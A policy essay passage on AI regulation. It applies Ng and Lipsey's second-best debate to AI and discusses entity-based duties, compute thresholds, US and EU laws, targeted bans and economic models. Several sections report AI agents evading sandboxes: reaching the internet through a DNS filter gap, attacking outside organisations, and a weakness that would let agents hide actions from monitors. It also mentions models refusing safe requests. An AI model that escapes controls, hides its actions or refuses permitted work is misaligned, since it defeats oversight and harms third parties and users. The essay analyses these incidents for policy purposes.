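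Ng and Lipsey both assume that the direction of the best setting is unknown, but Ng measures direction from the first-best rule and Lipsey from the status quo. Ng assumes that faults elsewhere are as likely to push the best setting up as down, so $E[\theta]=0$ and the move gains $s^2$ on average. Lipsey assumes that the best setting is as likely to be above the present one as below it. If it is also as far above as below on average, then $E[\theta]=s$ and the move loses $s^2$ on average.

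Most real cases probably lie between the two. If $s=10$ and $E[\theta]=3$, moving to the first-best rule gains 40 on average, but moving to 3 gains 49. We have no special reason to expect either the first-best rule or the status quo to be at $E[\theta]$.

Lipsey's model is a rough check on the formula. If the best tax on Z is 4.6 per cent, the formula implies that abolishing any tax below 9.2 per cent lowers welfare, which is close to the 9.6 per cent that Lipsey calculates. If the best tax is 26.1 per cent, the formula gives 52.2 per cent, while Lipsey calculates 61 per cent. The approximation is worse for large taxes, as expected for a curve that levels out.

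The formula also helps with a charge that Ng and Lipsey (2016), in their *Editor's Introduction* to the symposium on their dispute, describe as part of their main disagreement. Lipsey holds that Ng's rule, if correct, would overturn the theorem of the second best. Ng answers that his rule concerns only the average outcome, and he seems to be right. Suppose that $s=4$ and that $\theta$ is equally likely to be +10 or −10. Moving to the first-best rule loses 64 in one case and gains 96 in the other. The average gain is 16, but the theorem still holds because the move may do harm. The example also limits Lipsey's point about settings close to the first-best one, because on Ng's assumption the chance that the move lowers welfare never exceeds one half, however small $s$ is.

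Lipsey's position that it doesn't matter where the status quo is also faces a difficulty. Suppose a tax stands at 10, the government's best guess is that 10 is right, and a clerical error then cuts the tax to 4. If ignorance is always centred on the status quo, the best guess must now be 4, although nobody has learned anything about the economy. Centring ignorance on present policy is reasonable only if that policy carries some information, for instance because earlier governments adjusted it after seeing what went wrong.

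Ng's centre also needs a justification. He has to assume that the government knows the first-best setting and that the interactions don't tend to push one way. In an economy that taxes most goods, they may well tend to, as they do in Lipsey's model.

Lipsey would probably reject the formula. He argues that nobody can calculate the expected value of a large jump without knowing the curve over the whole distance, and the formula avoids this problem only by assuming the curve's shape. The assumed curve is also concave everywhere, so the formula can't address his objection that real curves level out.

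### Staying put when AI systems keep changing

Neither economist discusses AI, so applying this to it is an inference. Suppose that a new capability appears and no safety requirement covers it. If only its direct harm counted, the best strictness would be 10. Having no requirement is a departure of −10 from the first-best rule, and imposing one of strictness 10 changes expected welfare by $100 + 20E[\theta]$, which is positive as long as $E[\theta]$ is above −5. The regulator should prefer this requirement to none unless it expects the interactions to cut the best strictness by more than half. If it expects the best strictness to be 4, imposing 10 is slightly worse than doing nothing, although imposing 4 is better than either.

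This assumes that the regulator can estimate the direct harm. If it can't, its position is closer to the one Lipsey has in mind, but trust in the status quo is a weak reason for leaving things alone here. A tax that has survived for decades may reflect some experience, whereas a capability that appeared last month has no requirement mostly because it is new. Developers may have safeguards of their own, and general laws on negligence and hacking still apply, but nobody chose that level of protection with the new capability in mind.

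It is also unclear what staying put would mean. Lipsey means holding the policy constant. If a government leaves a tax on peanuts unchanged, next year's peanut market will probably be much like this year's, but an unchanged AI rule would apply to different systems each year. Suppose the best strictness rises from 10 to 12 to 14 over three generations of systems while the requirement stays at 10. The losses from doing nothing are then 0, 4 and 16 for the three generations. To hold risk constant, a regulator would have to keep tightening the requirement or keep new systems off the market. Waiting is therefore not a neutral choice, though it may still be right if the delay is short and the regulator uses it to learn something.

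Lipsey's point about administrative cost applies quite well to AI. He argues that new products come and go so quickly that working out the first-best rule for each would waste officials' time. Measuring the direct harm of every AI system is likely to be slow and expensive too, and a developer may have replaced the system before the regulator finishes. This counts much more strongly against requirements fitted closely to each system than against a simple duty that applies to all of them, so it is not a general argument for having no rule.

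The doubts about concavity may be more serious for AI safety than for taxes. Suppose a developer keeps ten copies of a dangerous model, protecting each copy costs 1, and the theft of any copy would cause a loss of 50. A thief needs only one copy and can find any that is unprotected. The total loss is then 50 if the developer protects no copies, 55 if it protects five, and only 10 if it protects all ten. A regulator unsure whether to require full protection or none should not choose partial protection, although the quadratic formula would recommend it.

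Lipsey would replace general rules with narrower questions. Economists can often say which policy would cut pollution by a given amount at the least cost, or where a bridge would most reduce congestion, without a theory of the whole community's welfare. An AI regulator could ask which requirement would most reduce break-ins at hospitals. Ng objects that a bridge may relieve congestion in one place but make the whole road system worse. Similarly, attackers shut out of hospitals might turn to schools. *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* accepts that such side effects can happen. Lipsey would have officials estimate the ones they can foresee and use their judgement about the rest.

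## The case for broad duties on AI developers

Some duties are worth imposing even if the regulator cannot predict side effects like these. Requiring developers to guard their models against theft makes attacks harder, whether or not flaw-finding tools help attackers more than defenders overall. Defenders can usually buy access, while thieves are mostly people the developer would have turned away. Requiring developers to report accidents is useful whichever hazard turns out to matter. Neither duty limits a capability, so the regulator doesn't need to know whether the capability is a complement or a substitute.

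Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that such duties apply to companies. Under what they call *entity-based regulation*, a law covers a developer because of some fact about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, and then governs the company's activities as a whole. Model-based regulation applies because of a property of a single model, and use-based regulation because of how someone uses a model.

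### Regulating the company

Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building the most advanced ("frontier") systems.

American law already regulates banks and insurers largely through broad duties on the company, but it approves drugs one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to the fact that a pill already sold will not usually become more dangerous if its maker grows careless, while a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, since the safety of AI services depends on continuous monitoring. Ball (2025) also notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their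 models almost weekly.

Some risks do not come from a model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and build its own system with it, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety controls. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has one model that can act on its own but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that does. A regulator that examined each model separately might find neither very worrying. The danger comes from using them together, which only someone looking at the whole company would notice.

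Ball and Ramakrishnan propose which companies the law should cover (its scope) but not what those companies must do (its level). They describe requirements ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face, without choosing among them. A regulator could therefore accept their trigger and still impose a targeted restriction on the companies it covers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to help the government find out what the risks are. Ng, by contrast, asks what a government should do with the information it already has.

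### Problems with models and uses as triggers

The best-known model-based proposal in the United States was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered models whose *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeded 10²⁶. This threshold was a rough way to pick out the next generation of large models, and no research had found that models become dangerous at that point.

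In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Such models also do better when they have more time to think, which training compute does not measure. The following year OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch's researchers expected compute to grow again with the next generation, so it is still a guide to capability, but a less reliable one than it was.

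Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data for it. The total exceeds the threshold only if the operations used to generate the data count. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to count training runs that fail and restart, and models that go on learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that different states could answer these questions differently and that developers would have reason to exploit the answers, not that the questions are unanswerable.

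Instead of relying on compute, a law could cover any model with a specified dangerous property, such as the ability to help make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. And if the law applies only once somebody finds a dangerous capability, a developer has a reason not to look for one. For example, if being covered would cost a developer $50 million and it thinks a test has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the capability, running the test carries an expected penalty of $15 million, plus the cost of the test.

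The best argument for broad duties is probably that they give developers less reason to avoid testing their models, which matters because the regulator gets much of its knowledge about capabilities from developers. An entity-based trigger covers a company whatever its tests show, so testing can't bring the company under the law. The company still has some reason to avoid testing, though, if the regulator uses the results to impose restrictions.

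Rules on uses have different weaknesses. If a model deceives people, its users are poorly placed to notice, and they may be the victims. Lawmakers would also have to foresee AI's important uses, which keep multiplying. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such rules can cost more than rules on developers because they apply to many more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects decisions such as hiring. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

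The Texas example counts against loose drafting more than against use-based rules in general. A law that covered only the final decision to hire or reject someone would not have this problem. The example is also based on a reading of the bill's text, so it does not show what compliance would have cost.

### The duties in current law

None of the four main laws imposing general duties on AI developers uses research spending as its trigger. Three of them work as follows.

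| Law | Whom it covers | Who has extra duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

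The fourth is SB 315 in Illinois, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, its requirements resemble California's, with independent safety audits added. As of December 2026, the European and Californian duties apply, and the other two sets are about to take effect.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and control severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety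 incident.

New York's deadline is 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these deadlines apply to every developer of a frontier model, and each must also publish a basic report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Large developers must also register with the state, publish a safety framework and review it every year, and send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

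Each of these laws is uniform only within its scope. Suppose two companies train equally capable models above New York's compute threshold, one with revenue of $600 million and the other with $400 million. Both must report incidents, but only the first must publish a safety framework. A third company that trains an equally capable model with slightly less compute than the threshold has none of these duties.

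The American laws combine a model-based trigger with duties that extend to the rest of the company's work. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, although it inherits the problems of counting compute. New York's release reports also depend on what counts as a "substantially changed" model, the kind of question Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid. They would have developers report at regular intervals on all their systems, as the quarterly summaries do for internal use.

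Some of the laws also specify hazards. New York's is defined by the size of the harm, and its quarterly summaries cover risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports. California's law has a similar test but also specifies how the harm comes about, for instance through help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, likewise lists four risks that they should always assess.

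Naming a hazard in this way requires much less knowledge than restricting a capability. Lawmakers can require developers to look for routes to a biological weapon, for example, without deciding in advance which capabilities would provide one. Other parts of the EU Act go further, banning some uses and listing others as high-risk.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI imposed a broad restriction on itself. A model in training was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. On 20 September it found a gap in the filter on the *domain name system*, which translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot through that gap. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet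 restrictions* reports that the company would not end the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it.

OpenAI had found the gap that was the immediate cause, but it did not know how far the problem extended. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a review found other cases in which models had reached outside services through the same system, and that monitoring had not rated all of them as seriously as expected. Staff had sometimes assumed that a model had not got out because it had failed to get the information it was searching for.

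A targeted response would have stopped only the affected run and left other models training behind controls that OpenAI no longer trusted. Tests during the pause suggest that this distrust was justified. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

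OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended the pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company says the pause lasted 11 days, a figure that counts from the day of the incident. It replaced the pause with a narrower rule that frontier models train without access to the live internet until better safeguards justify restoring it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

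OpenAI had followed a similar course in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks it stopped one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. In both cases the company started with a broad restriction and narrowed it as it learned more, which is roughly how the best policy changes with information in Ng's theory.

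A regulator could not easily copy OpenAI's pause. OpenAI was restricting its own systems, knew them better than any outsider would, and could lift the pause as soon as it was satisfied, whereas a legal ban on training might take months to remove. The pause also caused little disruption because it was short. OpenAI said in a statement that it expects to "hit pause" again (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026), and the next pause may be more disruptive.

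### Triggers that stop working

Lawmakers use compute and revenue as proxies for danger. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, calls it *governance misspecification* when a rule's proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. A fixed compute threshold can miss a small model that performs as well as a large one. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold can also start to cover ordinary models from smaller firms that may struggle to comply.

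Lawmakers can update a threshold, but only if someone in government follows the technology closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a company's spending changes more slowly than its models and is easier for non-specialists to follow. That seems right, though they offer no figures. Their spending threshold also handles some cases better than a revenue threshold does. A company with $2 billion from investors and no product on sale has no revenue, so New York would not count it as a large developer, but its research spending would put it over Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

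A developer might try to stay below the threshold for these duties by splitting into several companies. Bank and employment regulators can already treat linked companies as one, and New York counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold. Such a split would also be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

The spread of dangerous capabilities to small developers is a harder problem. Ball expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If that continued, a system that cost $1 billion to develop today would cost $10 million in two years, far below the sample trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer. They would still regulate the frontier, where new capabilities are likely to appear first, and spend heavily on protecting infrastructure. They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten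 personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

### The cost to harmless systems

A broad duty also applies to harmless systems. Suppose that assessing each of 50 systems costs $2 million, or $100 million in all. The duty pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. If the regulator knew that only five of the systems were dangerous, assessing those five would achieve the same reduction for $10 million. A broad duty therefore makes more sense when identifying the dangerous systems would cost more than the $90 million it would save.

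High thresholds for coverage spare small companies the cost of compliance, and buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer under New York's law. These thresholds do less to limit the cost of covering a large developer's harmless products. A law can reduce that cost by requiring one company-wide safety framework, with detailed testing only where an initial check finds something worrying. The rule would then be the same everywhere, but the amount of work it required would vary.

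### Reports that reveal little

A developer can file every document on time and still tell the regulator nothing useful. OpenAI's September incident shows how this could happen even to a company acting in good faith. Its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Anyone who read it on 19 September would have learned what the company believed, but not that the filter had a hole in it.

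Incident reports are more informative because they describe something that happened, but a developer can only report an incident it has noticed. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer establishes that an incident has occurred or has reasonable grounds to think so. A deadline like that could have shortened the 30 days OpenAI took to report the incident, but not the 54 days it took to discover it. The incident also probably would not have counted as critical, since the Australian authorities found that the agent had not reached any individual's personal data.

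The best reply is to have outsiders check. Illinois will require audits, and New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help the state review safety frameworks. Some evidence suggests this can work. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. If an audit ended with a list of faults, the regulator would not know whether they had been repaired either.

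## The case for restrictions aimed at named hazards

Audits and incident reports help a regulator find dangers but do not remove them. When a danger is obvious, forbidding it may be simpler. A better safety framework would not help when a company's only product turns ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. The EU has banned such products since 2 December 2026.

People who favour targeted restrictions argue that AI causes harm in particular ways, and that a rule covering every system has to be too general to prevent most of these harms. They also object that broad rules burden harmless and protective systems, which can leave people less safe.

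### Rules on uses and access

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its uses have so little in common. The same model can write children's stories that are unsuitable for children, legal drafts that contain invented facts, and code that has security holes. A rule for the model has to ignore these differences, so lawmakers fall back on technical properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but are poor guides to any of the harms.

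Earlier AI systems were easier to regulate as a group because most of those that worried lawmakers helped decide whom to hire, lend to or accept as a tenant, and they raised similar questions about fairness. For general-purpose models, Wang and colleagues propose that regulators look at each use and at the whole chain of events that leads to harm. For instance, a court that fines lawyers for filing invented citations discourages that harm whichever model the lawyers used.

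This is a good argument for dealing with everyday harms where they occur. It is less persuasive for theft, since someone who steals a model will not obey rules about how to use it.

A regulator can also limit who may use a capability. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that most of the worrying scenarios depend on particular capabilities and who has access to them, not merely on a model existing. He suggests that providers could watch for unusual use and check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, much as banks do. He thinks these measures are worth considering but does not claim they are clearly right.

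Such *access-based* rules could avoid much of the difficulty with complements and substitutes. Suppose that 950 defenders and 50 attackers want a tool that writes exploit code. A ban would stop all of them. An identity check that turned away 100 of the defenders and 40 of the attackers would leave 850 defenders and 10 attackers with access, or 85 defenders per attacker instead of 19. The regulator would need to know something about the users but would not have to decide whether the tool does more harm than good when everyone can use it. The check would be much less useful if the attackers could download a similar tool elsewhere.

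Stout also worries that broad oversight could weaken defence. He expects security to depend on many firms and individuals having their own defensive AI systems, and he thinks having a few licensed organisations check every system could slow the spread of these defensive systems, though he does not estimate by how much.

Broad restrictions can also make models less useful in ordinary work. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a set of tests in which models sometimes refused plainly safe requests for mentioning a sensitive subject. They think rules tend to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify a harm and the party best placed to prevent it.

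A law about one harm can still be too broad. Federal courts blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive election videos and images because the laws could have discouraged parody and satire. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer objects to an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring because, he says, it defines AI so loosely that it may cover centuries-old statistical methods. He reports working with companies that gave up hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms were more meritocratic than human judgement alone. This is one economist's account of his clients, not a measured effect, but a law against discrimination could plausibly increase discrimination in this way.

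### The EU's bans and high-risk list

The EU's new ban has a very clear target. The law, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

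Lawmakers could ban these products without knowing how image generation interacts with other hazards. The products are made to cause harm, and it is hard to think of a protective use that the ban prevents. Other image generators can stay on the market.

EU lawmakers still needed somebody to notice the harm before they banned sexualized deepfakes. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, the ban followed international outrage after the chatbot Grok briefly let users of the social network X make such images. Lawmakers can often wait for a new product's first victims before writing a ban, but that would be a terrible policy for engineered pathogens.

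The ban had little visible effect on its first day. UA.News, citing a German think tank, reports that nine of the ten most popular websites for making fake nudes were still accessible in the EU. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. It is too early to call the ban a failure, but narrow bans, like broad duties, need authorities to enforce them.

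The European Commission announced the start of the ban the same day in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. Getting a few large companies to remove an app may be easier than finding each developer. Wang and colleagues' advice to look at the whole chain also supports going through these companies.

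For other uses, the AI Act imposes extra duties instead of a ban. Its list of *high-risk* uses includes running critical infrastructure, managing workers and some kinds of law enforcement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028. A long list requires much more work from regulators than a single ban, because they have to work out what counts as safe for each use.

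### How sure a regulator needs to be

The regulator knows whether to tighten or loosen requirements on AI that makes fake nudes, but for most capabilities it has only an opinion. The equal-odds model of informational poverty can be adapted to work out how accurate that opinion must be to justify a targeted restriction.

Suppose the regulator assigns probability $p$ to a capability being a complement of some hazard, in which case the best requirement is stricter than the first-best rule by $d$. Otherwise the capability is a substitute, and the best requirement is looser by $d$. The loss is again the squared distance from the best requirement.

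If the regulator tightens the requirement by the full $d$, it loses nothing when it is right. When it is wrong it ends up $2d$ away from the best setting, so its average loss is

$$(1-p)(2d)^2 = 4(1-p)d^2.$$

Leaving the requirement alone loses $d^2$ in either case. The full restriction is therefore better only if $4(1-p)$ is less than 1, so $p$ must be above 3/4. A regulator that considers a capability twice as likely to be a complement as a substitute is only 67 per cent sure, so it would do better on average to leave the requirement alone than to impose the full restriction.

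A smaller correction requires less confidence. For example, tightening by $d/2$ is worthwhile if $p$ is above 62.5 per cent. The best correction is still $(2p-1)d$, which gains $(2p-1)^2d^2$ over making no correction. With $d=10$, the full and best corrections compare as follows.

| Probability of being right | Gain from the full correction | Best correction | Gain from the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
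| 60% | −60 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 60 | 8 | 64 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 | 100 |

At 60 per cent confidence, even the best correction achieves only 4 per cent of the gain possible with certainty. At 90 per cent, the full correction is nearly as good as the best one, so a simple ban may be sensible even if a finely adjusted rule would do slightly better.

Targeting therefore requires good information only about the capabilities being targeted. Suppose a regulator oversees 20 capabilities that don't affect each other. If it is 90 per cent sure about two and knows nothing about the other 18, it can gain 128 by setting special rules for those two and leaving the rest under the uniform rule. A regulator that was 60 per cent sure about all 20 would gain only 80 and would have ten times as many special rules to enforce.

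The required confidence also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the losses are $k$ times as large if the capability turns out to be a complement. The full restriction is then better than none if

$$p > \frac{3}{3+k}.$$

When $k$ is 1, the threshold is 75 per cent, as before. It falls to 25 per cent when $k$ is 9 and to 10 per cent when $k$ is 27. A regulator could then be right to restrict a capability that it thinks is *probably* a substitute, because the outcome would be so much worse if it were not.

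Much of the disagreement about biological capabilities could be about the value of $k$. If detailed help with virology can contribute to a pandemic that kills millions, $k$ looks very large. But if the same help could produce a vaccine during a natural pandemic, restricting it might also lead to a great many deaths, which makes $k$ smaller. A severe hazard lowers the threshold only if the protective uses of the same capability are worth much less than the harm it could do.

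### How AI companies restrict single hazards

OpenAI has used an access-based restriction for its GPT-6 Astra model. In September 2026 it rated Astra's cyber capabilities Critical, the highest level in its safety framework, which no earlier model of its had received. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. That month OpenAI also began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the company plans to give more people access and loosen the cyber safeguards for them.

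This restriction seems a reasonable response to a capability that helps both attackers and defenders. OpenAI did not have to work out the overall effect of releasing the capability to everyone, and ordinary customers could still use Astra for other work. But the restriction leaves out defenders whom OpenAI has not chosen, and a small hospital may need help finding flaws more than a large security company does.

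Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons and help with new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. With a single threshold for "dangerous in biology", the company would have had to apply its strictest safeguards earlier or its basic ones later. Separate thresholds also require Anthropic to make more judgements about its own products.

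Anthropic also paused training selectively. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The next month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Other training could continue, so the pause was probably much less disruptive than OpenAI's broad pause in September.

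A selective pause works only if the company can tell which environments are risky. Someone sorting training tasks by how closely they related to hacking might well have classed the blog-post task behind OpenAI's September incident as safe. OpenAI's approach is better until the company understands what went wrong, after which Anthropic's is better.

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

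Filtering is especially attractive for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot check who is using them. But filtering removes the same knowledge for a vaccine researcher as for an attacker, so the developer needs more confidence that the material mainly worsens the hazard than it would need to require an identity check.

### Restricting the most damaging sectors

Economists have also modelled restrictions on the sectors where AI could do the most damage. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be seriously harmful, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

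Society learns by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. In the model's numerical example, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. The model's learning formula lowers this to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster. The best course is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster.

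Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government can correct this by taxing the use of the new technology in sector $i$ at

$$\tau_i = \mu\lambda\eta_i\,\frac{\delta_i-\gamma_i}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N.$$

Here $\delta_i$ measures the damage to society and $\gamma_i$ the part that falls on the company, so the tax is higher where the company ignores more of the damage. The technology is harmful with probability $\mu$, a harmful technology would cause its disaster at rate $\lambda$, and the sector would be unable to switch back with probability $\eta_i$. The technology has quality $Q_N$ and growth rate $g_N$, and society discounts the future at rate $\rho$.

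The right tax can differ greatly between sectors. With the paper's figures and the slower growth rate, the initial tax should be about 21 per cent of output in a sector where a disaster would do damage worth twice the sector's output, and about 99 per cent where the damage would be worth five times output.

A single tax rate for all sectors delays AI adoption in all of them, but it does not change the order in which they adopt. The companies that would lose least in a disaster still go first. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors rank in the same order by damage to companies as by damage to society. They point out that AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would let those companies adopt before others whose use of AI is much less dangerous.

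If the government cannot set a different tax for every sector, it can bar the most damaging sectors from using the technology until a certain date and leave the others free. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation, but not that it is better than a uniform tax. They find that combining the two works better than either alone. A short delay for every sector would usually be better than no regulation too, because all the companies adopt too early, so the result supports targeting less than it first appears to.

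The model also assumes that the regulator knows something about the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this reasonable and cite the EU's high-risk list as an example. But in their model the damage in one sector does not depend on what happens in another, so there are no complements or substitutes. The model is a good argument for treating sectors differently when their direct harms are known to differ, which Ng would accept too, but it doesn't help a regulator that doesn't know how restricting one capability will affect the use of others.

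They suggest that society might learn about the risks by letting a few sectors adopt the technology early, though they leave this for later work. Such learning would be another advantage of a partial ban over a general delay.

### Which company should meet the standard

Rules about how AI is used often apply to the firm that adapts a general-purpose model to a particular field. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows why the regulator also has to consider the firm that built the model.

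In the simplest version of the model, the developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and a specialist then decides how much to add. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The finished product earns revenue equal to its total safety, so customers will pay for safety. But if the firms split the revenue equally, each gets only half of what its own effort brings in.

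Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer adds 0.25 for the same reason. The product then has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the requirement lets the developer spend nothing on safety and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist complies rather than withdraw because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, and safety falls to 0.49.

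The fall can be larger. A requirement of 0.4 lowers safety to 0.4, and any other requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer makes more money by carrying on as before. The paper proves that for any division of revenue in which both firms get a share, some weak requirement backfires in this way.

Stronger requirements avoid the problem, but it matters who has to meet them. These results follow from the model's equations when revenue is divided equally.

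| Required safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the specialist | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict requirement on the specialist alone doubles safety but eliminates the specialist's profit. Requirements on both firms achieve the same safety and leave both better off than without regulation.

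The firms need a law to do something profitable because the developer would earn less if it acted without one. If it voluntarily raised its contribution to 0.5, the specialist would still add only 0.25. The specialist's profit would rise to about 0.31, while the developer's would fall to 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't make the effort. A legal requirement assures each firm that the other will do its share. The paper suggests that this could help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

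The paper also simulates a version in which customers pay for both performance and safety. Weak requirements aimed mainly at the specialist also backfire in this version, while requirements that fall about equally on both firms tend to benefit both.

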